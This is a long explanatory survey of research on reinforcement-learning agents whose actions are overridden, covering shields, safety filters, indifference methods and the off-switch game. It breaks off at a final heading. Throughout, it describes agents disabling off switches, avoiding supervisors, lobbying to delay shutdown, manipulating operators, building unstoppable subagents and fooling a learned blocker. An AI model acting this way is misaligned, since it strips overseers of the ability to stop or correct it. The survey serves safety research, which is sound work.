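Orseau and Armstrong studied one kind of override, in which a fixed safe policy takes over from a learner for a while. An agent may also carry out an action it didn't choose because a supervisor vetoes a single move, a filter reduces a steering angle, or a damaged motor turns a wheel the wrong way. Langlois and Everitt's *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* covers all of these with one model and works out which learning algorithms adapt to them. Whether an algorithm adapts depends on how it judges an action and on which action the designer writes into its training record.

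### Separating the proposal from the action

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement-learning task as a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, a discount factor, and the probability of each next state. The model assumes that the agent carries out whatever its policy selects. Langlois and Everitt drop that assumption by adding a function,

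P(a | π, s)

which gives the probability that the agent carries out action a in state s when its policy is π. They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process. The policy proposes an action, and the function determines what happens.

In the simplest example, the function enforces a list of permitted actions. Suppose a robot's policy gives forward a probability of 0.5, left 0.3 and right 0.2, and forward is not on the list. The function sets the probability of forward to 0 and scales up the other two to sum to 1, so the robot goes left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4.

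The function can depend on the whole policy, including what the agent would do in other states, so the model also covers a supervisor who tests the agent somewhere else before letting it act, or who inspects the internal activity of its neural network.

An agent that loses reward to such a function can move to states where the function interferes less, for instance by hiding from the supervisor or disabling an off switch. Langlois and Everitt call the tendency to do this an adversarial state incentive. The agent can also change its policy so that the function doesn't interfere in the current state, for instance by proposing an action that narrowly avoids triggering a constraint. They call this tendency an adversarial policy incentive.

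### Three learning objectives

The common learning objectives all lead to the same best policy in an ordinary decision process, but to different best policies once something modifies the agent's actions.

Reward maximisation, the most direct method, measures the total reward that a policy earns and searches for the policy with the highest total. Evolution strategies do this by trying many variations of a policy and moving towards the ones that earned more. The total includes the effect of every override, so this kind of learner has both incentives.

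Q-learning pursues Bellman optimality, which requires the estimates to satisfy

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × the expected value of max Q(s′, a′)

where R(s, a) is the reward for carrying out a in s, and the maximum is over every action in the next state, s′. The function P appears nowhere in this equation. A blocked action in s′ counts as if the agent could carry it out, so the resulting policy is the best one for a world without overrides. Langlois and Everitt thereby extend Orseau and Armstrong's result for Q-learning from interruptions to any modification of the agent's actions, provided that the agent still tries every action in every state often enough.

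The third objective, policy value, replaces the maximum with the value of the agent's next action, as Sarsa does. The virtual version draws that action from the agent's own policy, as in Safe Sarsa, and this learner also ignores overrides. The empirical version uses the action that the agent carried out. This learner takes account of overrides at later steps, but it chooses its current action as if nothing could replace it. It therefore has a reason to avoid states where a supervisor might step in, but not to change its proposal once it is in one.

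This mixture can leave the empirical learner without any stable policy. In one example, action 1 is worth 2 and action 2 is worth −2, whatever the agent does later. Action 3 gives a reward of 1 and returns the agent to the same choice, but if the policy always selects action 3, the function substitutes action 2. With γ at 0.9, an agent that currently selects action 1 values action 3 at 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so it switches to action 3. Once the agent always selects action 3, that action is worth 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, so the agent switches back to action 1.

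Leike and colleagues had observed that overrides changed the policy Sarsa learned but not the one Q-learning learned. They suspected that this was because Sarsa is on-policy, meaning that it learns the value of the policy it is following. But Virtual Sarsa is also on-policy, and it ends up with the same policy as Q-learning. The difference is that only Sarsa includes imposed actions in its value estimates.

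### A supervisor who checks a simulation

Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions on a small task called Simulation-Oversight. The agent first chooses whether to work in a simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. It can then complete the task as intended, exploit a flaw in the reward, or abort.

| | Complete | Exploit | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0 | 1 | −3 |
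| Reality | 2 | 3 | −3 |

If the agent enters reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort the real task.

Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times for 10 million steps, and each one learned the same policy in all its runs. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw everywhere, so the supervisor stopped them whenever they were in reality. An agent that chooses reality still has a 10% chance of ending up in the simulation, so the average reward for this policy is 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6. Empirical Sarsa also tried to exploit the flaw, but it chose the simulation, where nobody intervenes, and its average reward was 0.6. An agent that chose reality and did the task as intended would average 1.8.

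Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa started with the intended policy because of how the program broke ties, but then switched to policies that earned less reward. The evolution strategy, a black-box optimiser, found a policy that passed the supervisor's imperfect check.

Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are arguably the best of the four for the supervisor, even though they earn the least. Both keep openly trying to exploit the flaw, so the supervisor can see that the reward needs fixing. The delivery robot's log had the same diagnostic advantage after somebody blocked the robot's wheels. The drawback is also the same, because the learner never stops trying and so the block has to work every time.

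A second test included REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm. The agent chose among three options worth 1, 0 and −1, and the function that replaced its choices favoured options the policy made unlikely. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always proposed the best option and earned an average of −0.46. REINFORCE divided its proposals almost equally between the best option and the middle one, and earned −0.54. Choosing at random would have earned 0. The evolution strategy learned to propose mostly the worst option and earned 0.55. The task is artificial, but it shows that a policy-gradient learner can respond to overrides differently from the other algorithms. Langlois and Everitt left the explanation to later work.

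### An off switch and a bottle of whisky

Two more tests use grid worlds adapted from Leike and colleagues' *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In the first, an agent must cross a grid to reach a goal, and in one cell along the way a supervisor may stop it for the rest of the episode. The agent can prevent this by first going to a button that disables the off switch.

In the second, a bottle of whisky lies on the agent's direct path. Drinking it earns a small reward, but from then on a random action replaces the agent's own 90% of the time. Langlois and Everitt shrank this grid to four cells by two to make learning easier. Wandering at random reduces the agent's reward only slightly on such a small grid, so they also biased the random actions away from the goal.

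Langlois and Everitt report 15 runs of 100 million steps for each algorithm, but an appendix to their paper instead gives 10 runs of 10 million steps. Their results are the moves that the trained policies were most likely to make at their first opportunity.

| Learner | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
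| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

Virtual Sarsa's result on the off switch is the least certain. The algorithm's tendency to disable the switch rose again near the end of training, and individual runs moved back and forth between the two strategies. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to the learning rate, which they fixed at 0.1 because decreasing it over time made learning extremely slow.

Each learner failed in exactly one of the two worlds, either by drinking the whisky or by disabling the off switch. The two situations have the same form for a learning algorithm, because in both of them something replaces the agent's actions and the agent gets less reward as a result. People want the agent to accept the supervisor's intervention and avoid the damage from the whisky, but nothing in the equations distinguishes the supervisor's authority from the whisky's effect.

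The designer can mark the difference by choosing which action to put in the training record. Suppose the drunk agent chooses to go right but staggers left. If the record contains the executed action, "left", Q-learning learns that going left works as usual and learns nothing about being drunk. If the record contains the chosen action, "right", Q-learning learns that choosing "right" after drinking often leads away from the goal, and the agent learns to avoid the whisky. The designer could therefore record chosen actions after the whisky and executed actions at the off switch, and Q-learning would behave well in both worlds.

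Langlois and Everitt note that this works only if the override depends solely on the policy's behaviour in the current state, which rules out the supervisor who checks a simulation. The designer also has to distinguish the two kinds of override. That is easy when a supervisor's button sends a signal, and harder when a worn motor and a safety filter both reduce the same wheel's speed.

### Shields

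Safety engineers face the same choice about what to record whenever they train a learner behind a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places to put the shield. A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield checks the action the learner has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe. Unlike Simplex, it doesn't switch controllers.

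To build a shield, engineers write the safety rules in a formal logic and supply a rough model of how the environment can behave. A program then treats the task as a game in which the environment makes the worst moves the model allows, and finds the recoverable region, as Simplex's designers do. The shield permits every action that is certain to keep the system inside that region and blocks all others, so the learner keeps as much freedom as the model allows.

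One of Alshiekh and colleagues' examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and once the valve opens, it has to stay open for at least three seconds to limit wear. If the controller opened the valve at 94 litres, another 6 litres could flow in and fill the tank before the valve was allowed to close. The shield therefore prevents the controller from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, even though the tank isn't yet close to overflowing.

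This shield has to remember how long the valve has been open. If the learner observes only the water level, "close" will sometimes work at 50 litres and sometimes fail, and the learner can't observe why. The proof that a shielded learner still finds a best policy therefore requires that the learner also observe the shield's state. With a simpler shield, whose decisions depend only on what the learner already observes, the learner needs no extra information.

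Alshiekh and colleagues say their method's main drawback is that it needs a model of what is unsafe. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders and colleagues instead had a person watch the learner and block dangerous actions. A program trained on those decisions, the blocker, then took over. But according to Langlois and Everitt, the learner came to produce adversarial examples, inputs that a trained classifier gets wrong, and these defeated the blocker. A blocker trained on examples will have gaps, and a learner that earns reward when an action gets through will tend to repeat that action.

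### Four records of one blocked step

Suppose a robot on a grid is two moves from its goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, falling into the open stairwell directly ahead gives −100, and every other move gives 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The route to the goal starts with a move to the left, so that move is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. While exploring, the robot proposes "forward", and the shield replaces it with "stay".

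The robot is still in the same cell and has received no reward. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) lists four ways to record such a step. The table shows what Q-learning would eventually learn from each if the penalty were 5.

| Record | Contents | Learned value of forward | Learned value of stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Forward, reward 0 | 8.1 | No change |
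| Executed action | Stay, reward 0 | No change | 8.1 |
| Proposed action with a penalty | Forward, reward −5 | 3.1 | No change |
| Both | Forward, reward −5; stay, reward 0 | 3.1 | 8.1 |

Recording the proposed action teaches the robot that moving forward wastes one step and does no other harm, which is true only while the shield is on. In this cell the robot still prefers to go left, because 9 is more than 8.1. But if the shield had replaced "forward" with "left", both actions would be worth 9, and the robot could settle on proposing "forward" every time. It would then reach its goal while the shield was on, but fall down the stairs the first time somebody switched the shield off.

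Recording the executed action teaches the robot only true things, since staying in place does use up a step, with or without a shield. However, the robot learns nothing about moving forward, so its estimate for that action stays at its starting value. A starting value of 0 does no harm, but if it were 12, the robot would keep proposing "forward", the shield would keep holding it in place, and the estimate would never fall. Only a random exploratory move would get the robot out of the cell. A neural network could easily produce such a high estimate by generalising from other cells in which moving forward led to reward.

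A penalty makes "forward" the worst of the three actions, and that ranking would still be right if somebody removed the shield. The number itself is made up, since 3.1 is far from −100. The penalty also punishes the robot for the shield's mistakes. If the shield's model wrongly treats a safe doorway as a stairwell, the robot learns to avoid the doorway and may keep avoiding it after engineers correct the model.

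Recording both teaches the robot the true lesson about staying and the useful but inaccurate one about moving forward. With a preemptive shield, the robot can choose only from the safe actions, so the proposed and executed actions are always the same, and it never receives any evidence about the others.

### Comparing the records

Krasowski and colleagues compared the four records in simulation, mainly on a drone that had to hold its position while flying in a vertical plane. They trained each of five learning algorithms ten times. In some runs the safety mechanism replaced an unsafe action with a randomly chosen safe one, and in others with the closest safe one, a method they call projection.

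With both mechanisms, the penalty record led to the highest reward and the fewest interventions, and it even beat the average for learners that trained without any safety mechanism. Recording the executed action, alone or together with the penalised proposal, helped with projection but hurt with random replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that random replacement changes the action more, so the learner has to learn from actions its own policy would rarely choose. The effect was most visible in PPO, a widely used algorithm that assumes its training data come from its current policy. The researchers recommend a penalty where possible, and the executed action only for off-policy algorithms, which can learn from actions that another policy chose.

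An experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues suggests the opposite. Their robot had to visit two regions of a 15-by-9 grid while avoiding walls and another moving agent. In some versions, it gave the shield a ranked list of three actions, and the shield carried out the first safe one. The robot found the best path only when it submitted three actions and received no penalty for the unsafe ones. Otherwise, it found a worse path.

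A difference between the two tasks may explain this. The drone gets the most reward when it hovers at its target, well away from the limits the safety mechanism enforces, so avoiding those limits barely reduces its reward. A robot taking a short path around obstacles may have to pass right beside them. The ranked list also let the robot learn more from each step, by updating its estimates for up to four actions. Krasowski and colleagues warn that their simple constant penalty may need careful tuning elsewhere, and that a learner might find an unintended way to avoid it.

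If the shield will stay on after training, the newer work mostly favours letting the learner experience it during training. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) found that agents trained with a shield outperformed agents given one only afterwards, because agents trained without it had often learned strategies that the shield then kept interrupting. When researchers stopped training the policy on the filter's effects in one experiment in *FAITH* (2026), task return fell because the policy no longer adapted to the filter, and safety got slightly worse.

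*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) gives a proof that a policy trained in an environment where every action passes through the filter can still become the best of all safe policies. The proof does not cover tasks in which the filter's model is wrong or too cautious. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots keep the same filter in training and in use, and learn to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides.

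Such a robot adjusts its proposals so that nothing overrides them, in response to what Langlois and Everitt call an adversarial policy incentive. Designers want this when the filter is sound, because the robot can then avoid an override only by proposing something safe. The incentive becomes dangerous when the check is imperfect, as with the human-trained blocker.

### Removing the shield

One reason to remove a working shield is computing time. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026), the central filter for a team of 20 robots takes 16.9 milliseconds per step, about a third of the time available. It also needs every robot's position and proposed action, which the robots may be unable to share once they are deployed.

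A shield may correct a learner less as training goes on, even if the learner still needs it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) trained a policy to steer a drifting car, and the filter corrected the steering heavily at first and much less later. Such a decline shows only that the policy proposes acceptable actions in the situations the filter lets it reach. The policy could still propose unsafe actions in the situations the filter has kept it out of.

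Alshiekh and colleagues concluded that the shield has to stay on after training, whether the learner receives the ordinary reward or a penalty for a proposal that the shield replaced. If it receives the ordinary reward, it has no reason to stop making such proposals. A penalty gives it a reason to stop but doesn't guarantee that its final policy is free of unsafe actions.

The task reward can't be relied on to teach an agent to act safely. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent that trained without a shield among pools of lava reached a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training. In another test, where the agent had to avoid an adversary, the shield let it concentrate on its task instead of learning to escape by trial and error. This makes training faster, but the agent may never learn to escape by itself. *Compositional shield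 synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) notes that an agent that keeps exploring may violate safety even after it has finished learning.

Gadipudi and colleagues trained simulated robots to reach their goals without colliding, while a filter corrected every unsafe action. They used soft actor-critic, a common algorithm in which one network chooses actions and another estimates their value. When they removed the filter, the robots collided in 98% of episodes.

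They give two causes. The first is the grid robot's problem with "left" and "forward". The filter turns many different proposals into the same safe action, so a dangerous proposal and a safe one appear to have the same result, and the value network overrates the dangerous one. The second is that the filter prevented near-collisions during training, so the robots never learned how to get out of one.

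The researchers address each cause separately. To avoid overrating dangerous proposals, the robots learn only from the actions they carried out, using an algorithm that never estimates the value of an action missing from the data. To supply the missing experience, the researchers generate artificial states in which robots are about to hit something, compute what the filter would do there, and train the policy to copy it. No robot has to enter these states, so training stays free of collisions.

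The filter works by limiting how fast a robot may approach an obstacle. If h is the distance that remains before the robot enters a safety margin around the obstacle, and α is a positive constant, the rule is

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

If α is 2 per second, a robot half a metre from the margin may approach it at up to 1 metre per second, and a robot 10 centimetres away may approach at up to 0.2 metres per second. A policy that has learned to copy the filter will sometimes break this limit. Gadipudi and colleagues prove that the robot still can't collide if it never exceeds the limit by α times the width of the margin or more. If the margin is 10 centimetres wide, the robot may exceed the limit by less than 0.2 metres per second. Small errors don't add up over time, because the permitted speed falls as the robot gets closer. The proof applies to robots whose controller sets their velocity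 directly.

In simulation, policies that sensed only their immediate surroundings ran without the filter for 1,800 episodes and had no collisions. A rival method, which also trains with a filter but discourages unsafe proposals through the reward, led to collisions in up to 44% of episodes under the same conditions. When each robot observed the whole scene, the new method's policies collided in 7% to 8% of episodes with three robots and four obstacles. A policy trained with three robots also worked in larger teams, but it stayed free of collisions only in teams of up to eight.

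Gadipudi and colleagues also derive a limit on the probability of a collision, but it holds only if the artificial states cover the situations that the robots will meet in use. If a robot gets into a situation that those states don't cover, there is no filter left to correct its next action.

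## Agents that foresee being stopped

A robot that trains behind a shield learns about overrides by experiencing them, but an agent with a good enough model of its surroundings can predict a stop that has never happened before and act on that prediction. Yudkowsky raised this objection to safe interruptibility.

Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to prevent a stop it foresees. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A coffee-fetching robot has a reason to disable its off switch once it works out that the coffee won't arrive if someone uses the switch, even if it has no instinct for survival.

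Two designs try to remove the agent's reason to resist being stopped. Indifference leaves the agent's beliefs alone and changes its reward so that it has nothing to gain or lose from a stop. In the off-switch game, the agent is unsure what people want, so it takes a stop as evidence that its action was a mistake.

### Indifference and disbelief

Armstrong proposed indifference in 2010, and Soares and colleagues studied it in *Corrigibility* (2015). That paper sets five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button, and *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) restates them. The agent must have an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button. It must have no incentive to prevent or cause the press. It should build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise it should pursue its normal task.

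The simplest form of indifference pays the agent the same fixed amount, c, whenever the stop occurs, whatever the agent has done. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, proved that this affects behaviour in the same way as a false belief. Let Z be an event whose probability the agent can't influence, and let R be its ordinary reward. An agent that maximises

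R′ = c if Z occurs, and R otherwise

behaves exactly like an agent that maximises R and acts as if Z were impossible. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this effective disbelief.

The proof is short. If P is the probability of Z, a plan's expected reward under R′ is

P × c + (1 − P) × (the plan's expected reward if Z doesn't occur)

The agent can't change P, so the first term and the factor 1 − P are the same for every plan. The agent therefore ranks plans by how well they do if Z doesn't occur, which is the only case a disbelieving agent considers.

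Armstrong and O'Rourke compare this to a bet on a coin. An agent that is certain the coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. An agent that considers the coin fair will do the same if it receives a fixed reward whenever the coin lands heads, because losing the bet doesn't change its reward.

Suppose an agent is converting a company's records to a new format, and the operators will stop it partway with probability 0.3. If it works straight through, it earns 10 for finishing and 0 if they stop it. If it saves its work first, it earns 8 for finishing and 5 if they stop it.

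| Agent | Finish at once | Save first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 | 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.1 | Save |
| Indifferent | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3c = 7 + 0.3c | 0.7 × 8 + 0.3c = 5.6 + 0.3c | Finish |
| Disbelieving | 10 | 8 | Finish |

The indifferent agent still assigns a probability of 0.3 to the stop. A scheduling program that reads this forecast gets the right number and can keep a person on hand to take over. An agent that disbelieved in the stop would forecast 0 and mislead everyone who used the forecast. But the two agents make the same choices, so nobody could tell them apart by watching them work.

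The indifferent agent's beliefs are intact, but it does not prepare for the stop. If the probability of a stop is 0.3, it loses only 0.1 on average by not preparing. If the probability were 0.9, finishing at once would be worth 1 on average and saving first would be worth 5.3, but the agent would still finish at once.

Sometimes designers want an agent to ignore a probability. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a robot that hands out wristbands at a concert to guests who look old enough to drink, and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. Half the guests are adults, and judging by appearance is right two times in three. A person checks 1% of guests. The robot earns 1 for each drink it sells to someone with a wristband, and loses 1 whenever a check shows that it misjudged a guest.

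The robot earns an average of 0.99 per guest if it gives everyone a wristband, but about 0.50 if it judges guests by their appearance. The designers can remove the incentive to give everyone a wristband by cancelling the reward for every guest whom nobody checks. The robot then behaves as if a person will check everyone, and gives wristbands only to guests who look old enough, without needing a false belief about how rare the checks are.

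### When the agent can reach the button

The theorem applies only if the agent can't influence the event, but an agent can usually influence whether its stop button is pressed. Suppose the record-converting agent receives 5 if the operators stop it. Finishing at once then has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5, but disabling the button first would give the agent 10. If it received 15 for being stopped, it would do better to press the button itself.

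The payment therefore has to match what the agent would have earned without the stop. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this a corrective reward. At the moment of the stop, the agent receives

(expected future reward under the old goal) − (expected future reward under the new goal)

If the agent expected a reward of 10 from finishing and can earn 1 by staying switched off, the correction is 9. Its total is 10 either way, so it has no reason to press the button or prevent it from being pressed. Because the correction subtracts the reward under the new goal, the agent also has no reason to arrange in advance for being switched off to bring a high reward.

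Holtman tested a version of this correction on a simulated agent that runs a car factory. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six time steps, people decide they want no more petrol cars and press a button, and from then on the agent loses 2 for each petrol car. At each step, the agent can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and use the remaining capacity to lobby for the button to be pressed earlier or later. It predicts the future perfectly, because the program lets it run a copy of the simulated world.

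Without a correction, the agent lobbied for a later press whenever lobbying had any effect. When each effort could delay the press by one and a half steps or more, the press never came during the factory's 25 steps. Holtman then tried to balance the rewards by hand. The agent lobbied for a later press if an electric car earned 1.5 after the press, and lobbied for an earlier one if the car earned 2.5. Only at exactly 2 did it not lobby. An agent that calculated the correction for itself when the press came didn't lobby at all, however effective lobbying was.

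A small side effect can still change whether the agent interferes with the button. In one simulation, the agent pressed or disabled the button when doing so raised car production by 1%, but left it alone when doing so lowered production by 1%. Holtman's remedy is to make interference take a lot of effort. The agent could, for example, need a steady supply of signed messages from an operations centre to keep working, and the centre would stop it by ceasing to send them. To defeat this, the agent would have to break the encryption or attack the centre.

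The agent also has little reason to keep the correction. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that deleting it would not change the agent's expected reward. Holtman's agent does have an incentive to protect its whole reward function, but it accepted a bribe of six petrol cars to remove the correction. Adding a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function raised the bribe needed to 5,006 cars. Holtman warns that too high a penalty could lead an agent to devote a lot of resources to protecting its reward function from remote hazards such as meteorites. An attacker could also extort cars from the agent by threatening to change the function.

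### What the indifferent agent leaves undone

Holtman's agent predicts exactly when its button will be pressed, but it invests as if the button didn't exist. In one simulation, it could stop work for a step to double its later output of petrol cars. It did this in the last step before the press and never used the new equipment. In another, it did not take an opportunity to double its output of electric cars, although it would build only electric cars after the press.

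The indifferent agent also neglected what it would need in order to obey. Holtman added a process that would disable electric car production at step 10 unless the agent prevented it at step 3, which meant giving up one car. The uncorrected agent prevented it, but the indifferent agent didn't, so after the button press it built electric cars for a few steps and then stood idle. This kind of neglect would be dangerous in a machine whose shutdown procedure needs working parts, such as the cooling valves in a chemical plant.

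Subagents, which are agents built by the first one, are another problem. The factory agent could build a second petrol line run by a subagent that might or might not respond to a stop signal. Both kinds of subagent cost the same, and the indifferent agent had no preference between them. If it built the unstoppable kind, the main agent would stop making petrol cars after the stop signal, but the second line would continue.

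Holtman partly fixed this by adding a large penalty for every step at which a button press would leave the agent unable to earn a set minimum reward afterwards. With the penalty, the agent protected its electric car production and built only the stoppable line. But the penalty depends on what the designer thought to measure. Because the reward after the press counts finished cars, the penalty doesn't cover a subagent that builds only petrol engines.

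Another option was to give the agent only 90% of the correction. This gave it some stake in what happened after the press, and it chose the course of action that could be stopped. It also lobbied a little to delay the press. An agent that cares how well things go after a stop will also care when the stop comes, unless the designer separates the two.

Causal indifference, a later method by Jessica Taylor, tries to separate preparing for a stop from preventing one. The agent plans for a world with the stop and a world without it, and gives each a fixed weight that its own actions can't change. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the record-converting agent would save its work, because saving is worth 7.1 and finishing is worth 7. It would gain nothing by disabling the button, because the stopped world would still have a weight of 0.3. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, show that a causally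 indifferent agent prepares for the instruction to stop and avoids building subagents that won't obey it.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Neither kind of indifference ensures that people give the right instruction. Carey and Everitt describe an agent that can manipulate its operator. The operator wants a shutdown half the time, but after manipulation she may fail to ask for one. Manipulation increases the agent's task reward, so both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate her, even though they have no interest in whether she asks. They obey every instruction she gives, but the average result for her is still −1/4, compared with 0 for an immediate shutdown.

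Carey and Everitt therefore define a stricter standard, shutdown instructability, with three conditions:

- Obedience: if the person requests a shutdown, the agent and any subagents shut down.
- Vigilance: the agent makes sure that the person requests a shutdown whenever, on the information they have, continuing is worse than stopping.
- Caution: a shutdown never leaves the person worse off on average than a neutral outcome.

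Without the caution condition, an agent could satisfy the other two conditions and never have to shut down. For example, if it took over the only copy of a hospital's patient records, a well-informed person might never dare to switch it off.

An agent that meets all three conditions can't harm the person on average. The person asks for a shutdown, and gets it, whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, so the agent continues only when that is at least as good as stopping. Stopping is worth at least 0, so the overall average is also at least 0.

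Carey and Everitt also give an algorithm that meets the standard by maximising the task reward subject to the three conditions. But vigilance and caution are defined in terms of what the person really values, and engineers who could write that down could make the agent pursue it directly and would have much less need for a stop. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as penalising irreversible effects or having other AI systems debate the merits of the agent's plan, but these may not secure vigilance with the certainty that the definition requires.

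### The off-switch game

An indifferent agent learns nothing about its task from being stopped. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that an agent trying to serve people should learn from it, because people usually stop a machine when it is doing something they don't want.

In their game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, bypassing its off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to maximise the value to the person.

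If the person never makes mistakes, waiting is at least as good as either alternative, because the person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better. Indifference, by contrast, at best leaves the robot with no preference about its switch.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and the person makes the wrong decision with probability e. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it waits, the expected value is

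0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Waiting is therefore better as long as e is below 0.4. If e is 0.2, waiting is worth 4, twice as much as acting.

The advantage depends on the link between the stop and the value of the action. If lightning disabled the robot 30% of the time regardless of what it was doing, waiting would be worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, which is less than 2. A robot that treats the person as another random hazard therefore has a reason to disable the switch.

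When the person does stop the robot, its beliefs change. With e at 0.2, a good action leads to a stop 20% of the time and a bad one 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the action was good falls from 0.6 to

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.27

The action's expected value is now about −4.5, so the off-switch robot has no reason to look for another way of doing it. It gives up its plan as well as stopping moving, unlike the delivery robot, which might have tried the ford after the operator blocked its wheels.

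The drawback is that the person's mistakes also affect the robot's beliefs. In this example, 27% of stops prevent a good action, and the robot will then avoid similar actions that people would have liked. The robot can also draw the wrong lesson from a stop that has nothing to do with its action, as the delivery robot did when the operator was worried about a crowd. Denial messages can mislead language-model agents in the same way.

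### When the robot knows better

The robot has less incentive to wait as it becomes more confident that the action is good. Let p be the probability that the action is good and e the probability that the person judges it wrongly. If p is at least 0.5, acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10e. Waiting is better only if e is less than 1 − p, the probability that the robot would be wrong to act. The table shows the values when e is 0.1.

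| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 5 | Wait |
| 0.8 | 6 | 7 | Wait |
| 0.9 | 8 | 8 | Either |
| 0.95 | 9 | 8.5 | Act |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this result, and in some cases it is clearly right. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the child's decisions are poor.

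They also point out that people may make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their model, the person allows an action worth U with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where β measures how error-prone the person is. If β is 5, the person decides wrongly 12% of the time when 10 is at stake, and 40% of the time when only 2 is. A robot that uses this model would have more reason to leave its switch alone when a mistake would be costly.

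*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats the robot's uncertainty as a random draw by nature, so standard tools for games with incomplete information apply. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds a stage in which the person communicates preferences and the robot estimates their values with a machine-learning model. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the robot leaves its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain. The paper therefore warns against building such systems on models that produce a single best estimate without measuring its uncertainty.

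However, a robot that keeps learning about people's preferences becomes less uncertain, so it has less reason to wait. This does no harm if its confidence is justified. But people most need a stop button when a robot is confident and wrong, and in that case the robot will calculate that it should ignore them.

### When the human knows less

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption that the person knows everything the robot knows. They find that the robot may then do better by bypassing the switch, even if the person is perfectly rational and shares the robot's goal.

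In one of their examples, an AI assistant has code that will delete some files for a user. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which one of the two versions the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows the value of running the code in each.

| User's system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
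|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best response is to refuse if they have version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree if they have version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The overall average is then 1. If the assistant instead runs code written for 1.0 without asking, and asks only about code written for 2.0, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The older code is safe enough to run without asking, and asking only leads the user to block it when it would have worked.

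The assistant could fix this by telling the user which version the code suits. The user could then make the right decision every time, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2, and the assistant could always ask. Garber and colleagues prove that this works in general if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed. But giving the person only some more information, or allowing only limited communication, sometimes means that the assistant asks less often under the best strategy.

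Bypassing the user in this example serves the user's interests. But an assistant with the wrong values would also run code without asking, and the user could not tell the two apart. An organisation might therefore prefer an assistant that always asks and accept the lower average of 1.

The result also assumes that asking takes none of the person's time or attention. In the earlier example with e at 0.2, waiting is worth 4 and acting is worth 2, so the robot would stop asking if the time and attention each question took were worth more than 2.

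The philosopher Sven Neth raises two more general doubts in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their proof to a standard theorem that free information never has negative expected value. Neth objects that an AI agent may not value learning in this way. For instance, the theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, but an agent that handles risk differently can prefer to decide without the extra information. Even an agent that values learning may not be certain that the person's response will reveal their real preferences. The error rate e covers a simple version of this second doubt. The first is harder to answer, because nobody knows whether a capable AI system would meet the theorem's assumptions closely enough for it to apply.

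### Thornley's same-length preferences

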